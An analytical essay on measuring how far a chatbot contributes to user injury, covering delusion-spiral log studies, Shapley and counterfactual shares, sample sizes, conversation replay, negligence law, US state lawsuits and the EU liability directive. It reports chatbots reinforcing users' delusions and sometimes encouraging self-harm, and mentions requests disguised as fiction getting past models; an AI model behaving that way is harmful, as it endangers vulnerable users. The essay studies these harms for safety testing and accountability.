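Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to separate the chatbot's influence from the user's in about 390,000 messages from 19 people who had delusional episodes while using chatbots. Another AI model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of further ones, and how quickly that effect faded. A statistical model that allowed the chatbot to influence the user fitted the logs much better than one that did not.

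| Influence | Strength at first | Turns until it halves | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths and averages are in log-odds, where an increase of about 0.7 doubles the odds. A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect soon wore off. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. The largest accumulated influence was the chatbot's on itself, as it tended to keep endorsing a delusion once it had started.

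The figures in the table cannot be read directly as shares of blame. They show only how much earlier messages help to predict the user's later ones, with 0.38 for the chatbot's messages and 0.39 for the user's own. The user's earlier messages may themselves have been responses to the chatbot, so part of the 0.39 could belong to it. A third factor, such as a week without sleep, could also explain both the earlier and the later messages. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the experiment needed to settle the question would be unethical.

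The logs are more useful for improving the test. A developer that inserts an unsafe reply should check whether the model recovers over the following turns, because a model that doesn't correct its mistake gives the user many more chances to act on it. Logs also show how people in crisis write. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes 19 users' logs in detail. In response to the 69 messages confirmed to express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases and encouraged or enabled it in about 10%. The participants volunteered their logs because they felt a chatbot had harmed them, so those rates don't apply to users in general.

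### How common is each kind of user?

A test with equal numbers of stable users and users in crisis helps find failures, but its results need reweighting to estimate the risk to the public. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of possible suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns*. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations.

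These rates measure different things. OpenAI counted people over a week, while Anthropic's researchers counted conversations, and severe vulnerability covers more than suicidal planning. The researchers also excluded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so their figures are of little use for estimating violence against others.

The weight given to each type of user can greatly change the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of conversations with users in crisis lead to a dangerous plan, compared with 0.01% of conversations with stable users. In a test with equal numbers of each, about one conversation in 40 would lead to a dangerous plan. If only 0.15% of real conversations involve a user in crisis, the real rate is about one in 5,700.

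The developer should combine the risks in this way first and calculate shares afterwards. Averaging the percentages would give a group with almost no injuries as much influence as a group with many.

### From counts to shares

Suppose the developer runs 1,000 conversations for each combination and counts the dangerous plans. For simplicity, suppose the counts match the invented injury risks, so an unsafe reply has a 2% risk if the user checks with a doctor and 20% if she acts alone. The table gives the model's results under three baselines, including an invented earlier version, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

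| Baseline | Risk if user checks | Risk if user acts alone | Probability of necessity | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reply | 1% | 6% | 70% (62–78) | 39% (35–44) |
| No chatbot | 1% | 10% | 50% (39–61) | 29% (23–35) |
| Earlier version | 2% | 15% | 25% (11–39) | 14% (5–22) |

A thousand conversations are enough to estimate the first share to within five points. Changing the baseline moves it by as much as 25 points, so if a developer publishes only one row, readers can't see the most important choice it made. Using the earlier version as the baseline gives the lowest figures because that version was dangerous for people who acted alone.

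The second row also needs different data from the others. The developer would have to find out what people do without a chatbot, either from a control group or by giving simulated users a search engine and a forum.

The confidence intervals cover only sampling error, the variation expected if the developer repeated the same test, and not the chance that the simulated users are unrealistic. A million runs for each combination would shrink the first interval to a fraction of a percentage point, but the share could still be 39% with one set of simulated users and 53% with another. It would be more honest to repeat the whole test with several differently built sets of users and report the spread of results.

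### Rare injuries

Real injuries are far rarer than the dangerous plans in this example. To tell a risk p₁ from a risk p₂, a researcher needs roughly this many conversations in each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ is 1.96, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and z₂ is 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the risk is 1 in 100,000 with sound replies and 2 in 100,000 with the new model's, then

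n ≈ 7.85 × 0.00003 / 0.00001² ≈ 2.4 million

Researchers would expect about 24 injuries in one group and 47 in the other. By comparison, *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of whether personalised stories make distant policy risks feel closer, had a target of 300 people per group, enough to detect a shift in attitudes of 0.23 standard deviations. An injury study would need nearly 8,000 times as many people per group.

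A Shapley share needs four groups instead of two. If the drug risks were a thousand times smaller, at 1, 2, 6 and 20 in 100,000, the developer would need about 950,000 conversations in each group to estimate the model's share to within five percentage points. The formula assumes conversations are independent, but a hundred conversations with the same person provide much less information than one conversation with each of a hundred people. If an injury takes months to develop, researchers also have to follow people for months.

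Labelling errors make rare harms even harder to measure. Suppose a labelling model catches every real case but also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. It would flag about 101 conversations per 100,000 with sound replies and 102 with the new model's. The probability of necessity would appear to be 1% instead of 50%, and the developer would need about 160 million conversations in each group to detect the difference. People can correct these errors by reading every flagged conversation, about 2,400 in each group of 2.4 million. Moore and colleagues did this for the most sensitive messages and found that only 82 of the 133 messages flagged as violent were violent.

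A developer could afford to simulate a few million conversations. It would then have a precise count of stand-ins, but still no injuries.

A trial limited to real high-risk users would need fewer conversations, but these are the people an experiment could hurt most. If the risks in the two groups were 1 and 2 in 1,000, about 23,500 conversations in each group would be enough.

After release, sample size is no longer the obstacle. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and if 0.15% of them still show signs of suicidal planning, that is about 1.5 million people. The company could compare two versions that it believes to be safe, but it would still lack a record of what happened to people after they closed the app.

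### Replaying old conversations

A developer that distrusts simulated users can give the new model the messages real people sent to an earlier one. Mehta and colleagues recommend replaying real conversations as one way to make tests more realistic. The method works well for a single reply, which the developer can sample as often as it likes.

Replaying logged user messages to a new model works less well with each further turn. Suppose the old model proposed a schedule and the user replied that she would start it the next day. If the new model tells her to call her doctor instead, her logged reply no longer makes sense, because she is agreeing to a schedule that nobody has proposed. The new model may then respond to the confusion rather than the danger.

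Replaying a logged conversation with a new model becomes less reliable with each turn, because the user might have responded differently to the new model's replies. If there is a 90% chance at every turn that the user would have written much the same message, the chance that all the logged messages still fit is 35% after ten turns and 12% after 20. The better the new model is, the sooner its replies depart from the old ones, so replay is least reliable for the improvements the developer most wants to measure.

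One alternative is to leave the old model's replies in the log and ask the new model for only the next one. The conversation stays coherent, but the new model has to start from the old model's mistakes. If it tends to stay consistent with earlier replies, as the chatbots in the delusion logs did, it may look worse than it would have if it had handled the whole conversation. This method does measure whether the new model can rescue a conversation that has gone wrong, which is also useful to know.

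The most sensible compromise is probably to replay the user's logged messages until the new model gives a materially different reply, and then let a simulated user take over. This limits the guesswork to the turns after that reply. But those turns include the user's response to better advice, and the estimate of how much the original reply contributed to the harm depends on that response.

### From groups to one person

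Even a perfect test would give results for a group. In the drug case, the probability of necessity for the unsafe reply is 70% among users who act alone. Suppose half of those users have never missed a dose before and half have stopped the drug on their own in the past:

| User who acts alone | Risk after a sound reply | Risk after an unsafe reply | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never missed a dose | 2% | 26% | 92% |
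| Has stopped before | 10% | 14% | 29% |
| Both groups together | 6% | 20% | 70% |

The 70% is correct on average but doesn't fit either kind of user. The developer would have had a separate figure for each kind if it had divided users by experience when it wrote the test. But it can't divide them by everything that might matter, such as how much they sleep, what else they take and whether a sister phones every evening. The person who is injured will have a history that the developer couldn't have written into the test, and some of it may show that the average doesn't fit her.

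## What an advance estimate would change in court and in design

A developer's safeguards apply to everyone who uses its product, so a group average is the right kind of figure for choosing them.

### Choosing safeguards

The best-known American test for a precaution is a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

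B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Few safeguards remove a risk completely, so P is best read as the amount by which the safeguard lowers the probability.

Suppose that 1,000 users in the drug example get the unsafe reply and act alone, and that each injury costs $100,000. A safe reply would lower their risk from 20% to 6%. That would prevent 140 injuries and save $14 million, so a safeguard that costs $10 million is worthwhile. But the developer's Shapley share is only 7.5 percentage points, or $7.5 million, so a firm that spent no more than its share would reject the safeguard.

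A designer needs to know how much harm a change would prevent. The counterfactual figure of 14 points estimates this, whereas the Shapley value divides the harm between the parties. The 14 points may be too low, because on the earlier assumptions half of these users would have called a doctor after a sound reply, which would raise the number of injuries prevented to 165.

The same formula can compare two safeguards. If the chatbot refused to answer, and these users then faced the same 10% risk as people with no chatbot, the refusal would prevent 100 injuries. Suppose refusing cost $7 million, including the value of the help that users lost. The sound reply would still be better, because it would cost $3 million more but prevent at least 40 more injuries, worth $4 million.

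### When several parties could have taken care

In *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, Lando and Schweizer (2021) ask which rules of causation lead several parties to take enough care. In their model, due care is the combination of precautions that minimises the total cost of precautions and harm. Under a negligence rule, a party that takes due care pays nothing.

In one example, two firms can pollute a river. If one does, 70 fish die, and if both do, 100 die. Each fish is worth $1, and each firm can prevent its pollution for $49, so both should. But if both pollute, each firm is liable for only 30 fish under the but-for test, because the other 70 would have died anyway. So a firm that expects the other to pollute will choose to pay $30 in damages rather than $49 for prevention. If each expects the other to prevent its pollution, both will do so, because a lone polluter owes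 $70. Either outcome can persist under the but-for test, including the worse one, where both pollute.

Under the Shapley value, each firm pays ½(70 + 30) = $50, so prevention is cheaper whatever the other firm does. The NESS test also works in Lando and Schweizer's model, because it makes at least one careless firm liable for every loss that carelessness caused. They prove more generally that no wasteful outcome can persist if the careless parties together pay for all the harm their carelessness added.

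The but-for test can fail this condition when harms overlap, as when two companies' chatbots give a user the same unsafe schedule and either alone would have convinced her. It meets the condition when harms compound. In the drug example, the unsafe reply made a difference of 14 points and the user's decision made a difference of 18, for a total of 32, which exceeds the 19 points they jointly added.

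In this model, the Shapley value gives good incentives because someone works out what due care required of each party before calculating any shares. A firm that budgets by its share goes wrong because it skips that step. The table applies the step to one user who got the unsafe reply and acted alone, with each point of risk worth $1,000.

| Cost of the safeguard | Cost to the user of seeing a doctor | What due care requires | What the developer owes without the safeguard |
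|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $500 | Both precautions | $7,500 |
| $10,000 | $20,000 | The safeguard only | $14,000 |
| $10,000 | $500 | Seeing a doctor only | $0 |

In the first two rows, the developer saves money by installing the safeguard. In the second row, seeing a doctor would have cost the user more than it was worth, so she was not at fault and the developer bears all 14 points. If a court treated not seeing a doctor as fault regardless of the cost, it would charge the developer only $7,500, and the developer would have no financial reason to spend $10,000 on the safeguard. Lando and Schweizer show that their result still holds when the victim can also take precautions, provided that a careful victim gets full compensation.

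The third row is less convincing. It excuses the developer because the user should have seen a doctor, but many users won't, and a developer that has forecast this should plan for it. The model does not cover lapses of care, or cases in which one party acts after seeing what the other did, as a chatbot's user does. If every user saw a doctor, sound replies would prevent only 10 injuries per 1,000 users, worth $1 million. If 60% act alone after an unsafe reply and 30% after a sound one, sound replies prevent 103 injuries, worth $10.3 million. The safeguard costs $10,000 per user, or $10 million per 1,000 users, so in that case it is just worth building.

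### A better product can have a larger share

A developer also can't use the model's share of the added risk to tell whether a new version is safer. Suppose a new version suggests a slower taper, which lowers the risk for people who act alone from 20% to 16%. It also urges users to keep to its schedule even if their doctor changes it, which raises the risk for those who check with their doctor from 2% to 7%. If 60% act alone, the average risk falls from 12.8% to 12.4%. But the model's Shapley value for a user who acts alone rises from 7.5 points to ½(6 + 10) = 8, and its share of the added risk rises from 39% to 53%.

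*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* shows that this problem is unavoidable. No method can make the shares add up to the whole harm, treat equal contributors equally, assign no blame to those who contribute nothing, and also guarantee that a party never gets more blame for doing better. The simple counterfactual measure guarantees that doing better never increases a party's blame, but its scores needn't add up to the whole harm. For the user who acts alone, the score falls from 14 points to 10. This is another reason to use the counterfactual measure for design and keep the Shapley value for dividing losses.

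### Evidence of what the company knew

A developer that has estimated how many users will act alone can hardly tell a court that nobody could have foreseen them doing so. The estimate would also undercut a defense of misuse, which OpenAI has pleaded in *Raine*. If the developer's test included users who disguised their requests as fiction, and the model often complied, the developer knew before release that the disguise often worked.

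Florida's complaint against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, quotes the company's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might respond to unsafe input by "giving advice on committing crimes". The state argues from this that OpenAI has known for years that ChatGPT could advise people on dangerous acts. A general warning like that is weak evidence that anyone foresaw a particular attack. An estimate of how often a certain kind of user gets a certain kind of dangerous reply would be much stronger evidence.

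Claimants are likely to ask for such documents. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the families in the coordinated California cases will seek internal safety evaluations and records of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Forkast reports that state attorneys general told OpenAI in August 2026 to preserve records of its testing procedures or risk sanctions.

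An estimate could also expose a developer to punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. California allows them when a company consciously disregards people's safety. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a Ford Pinto had caught fire after a collision. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and cheap fixes were available. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. A jury would take a very dim view of a memo in which a chatbot developer priced a safeguard, found it worth having and rejected it because the company's share of the damages was less than that price.

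But a company doesn't escape liability by avoiding the test. Negligence covers what a developer should have known, and so does a statute cited in Florida's complaint, which imposes penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Florida also treats poor testing as a wrong in itself. It alleges that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google, that it tested the model for one week when proper testing would have taken months, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. One of its claims is for gross negligence.

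Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states that sued in October also allege insufficient safety testing, and that Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states are seeking penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections.

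An advance estimate would suit these state cases well. If the company had told parents its product was safe while its own forecast predicted serious injuries among teenagers, a state could use the forecast without proving what caused any particular injury.

The same document can help the developer. National Law Review argues that companies with thorough, documented and repeated safety testing will be in a much better position than those without it. Under Hand's formula, a developer could show that it looked for the danger, adopted the safeguards that were worth their cost and rejected one that would have prevented little harm. This defence depends on how the company acted on the results. A forecast of 200 injuries per 1,000 users helps a developer that then fixed the reply, but it is evidence against one that released the model unchanged.

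A company may ask its lawyers to commission the estimate to try to keep it confidential. It would then lose most of the estimate's benefit, because courts generally don't let a party use a document as evidence that it took care while withholding that document from the other side.

### Disclosure and presumptions in Europe

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a claimant with a plausible case can require the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The request must be necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A developer that shows a need for evidence could likewise ask for the user's relevant medical records or her conversations with other chatbots.

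The court also presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect". A seizure after an unsafe reply about stopping an anti-seizure drug would seem to qualify. A claimant who faces excessive technical or scientific difficulty in proving her case can also benefit from a presumption, but she must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

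The burden of proof could decide a close case. If the probability that the unsafe reply was necessary for the seizure is exactly 50%, a California claimant fails. Under the European presumption, the developer has to disprove causation, and 50% probably wouldn't be enough. Separate estimates for users who had and hadn't stopped the drug before would help a developer more. In the earlier example, the probability was 29% for those who had, which is some evidence that such a user would have had the seizure even without the unsafe reply.

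A developer that never made an estimate has nothing to disclose, so the disclosure rule alone might reward developers for not making one. The directive addresses this in its defence for undiscoverable defects, which protects a developer only if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge". A developer that skipped a standard test cannot use this defence if the test would have revealed the unsafe reply. A forecast that did reveal the danger would also defeat the defence, at least for that defect.

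### What no forecast can decide

Even if the forecast is right and 60% of users act alone after the unsafe reply, that doesn't establish whether a particular user was careless to do so. That depends on her own circumstances, such as whether she could get an appointment.

The 60% figure is relevant to her fault, though, and mostly helps her. If most people act on a confident reply, her lawyer can argue that she behaved as an ordinary person would. The developer can answer that common behaviour may still be careless, as when most drivers on a road exceed the speed limit, and a jury would have to decide between the two arguments.

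A computed share is more likely to mislead jurors than the four risks it is calculated from. Jurors who hear that the user's share is 61% may treat that as a finding about her, although the figure assumes that she was at fault and gives both sides equal weight. A judge could exclude the percentage but let an expert explain the risks.

### Lowering the share without lowering the harm

If courts or regulators relied on computed shares, developers would have a reason to reduce theirs, and some ways of doing so would protect nobody. For example, a developer could adopt a poor standard for a sound reply. Suppose the developer in the drug example uses as its standard a reply that only tells the user to call her doctor, without explaining the danger of stopping suddenly, and her risk if she then acts alone is 12% instead of 6%. The model's share for the same unsafe reply falls from 39% to 24%. If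 the developer then uses the poorer reply in its product, more people will be injured than with the better one.

The table compares this with other changes to the drug example.

| What the developer does | Model's share | Effect on injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Uses no chatbot as the baseline | 39% to 29% | None |
| Counts an inattentive parent as a contributor | 39% to 25% | None |
| Adopts the poorer standard for a sound reply | 39% to 24% | More, if users then get that reply |
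| Withdraws the version with the slower taper | 53% to 39% | 124 to 128 per 1,000 users |
| Adds a general notice to check answers | 53% to 39% | 120 to 110 per 1,000 users |

The last row uses the earlier assumptions about how users and jurors would respond to a notice.

Outside checks could prevent most of this. Doctors who don't work for the developer could write the standard for a sound reply. The developer could register that standard with an outside body before testing, as researchers register clinical trials. Independent testers could choose the simulated users and give the developer credit for a warning only to the extent that it prevented injuries.

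The developer should publish the four risks and the expected number of injuries along with any share, so that others can recalculate it with a different baseline. A regulator could then treat a smaller share as an improvement only if the expected number of injuries had also fallen. After release, outside researchers should compare the forecast with reported injuries, because the simulated users may have been more careful than the real ones.
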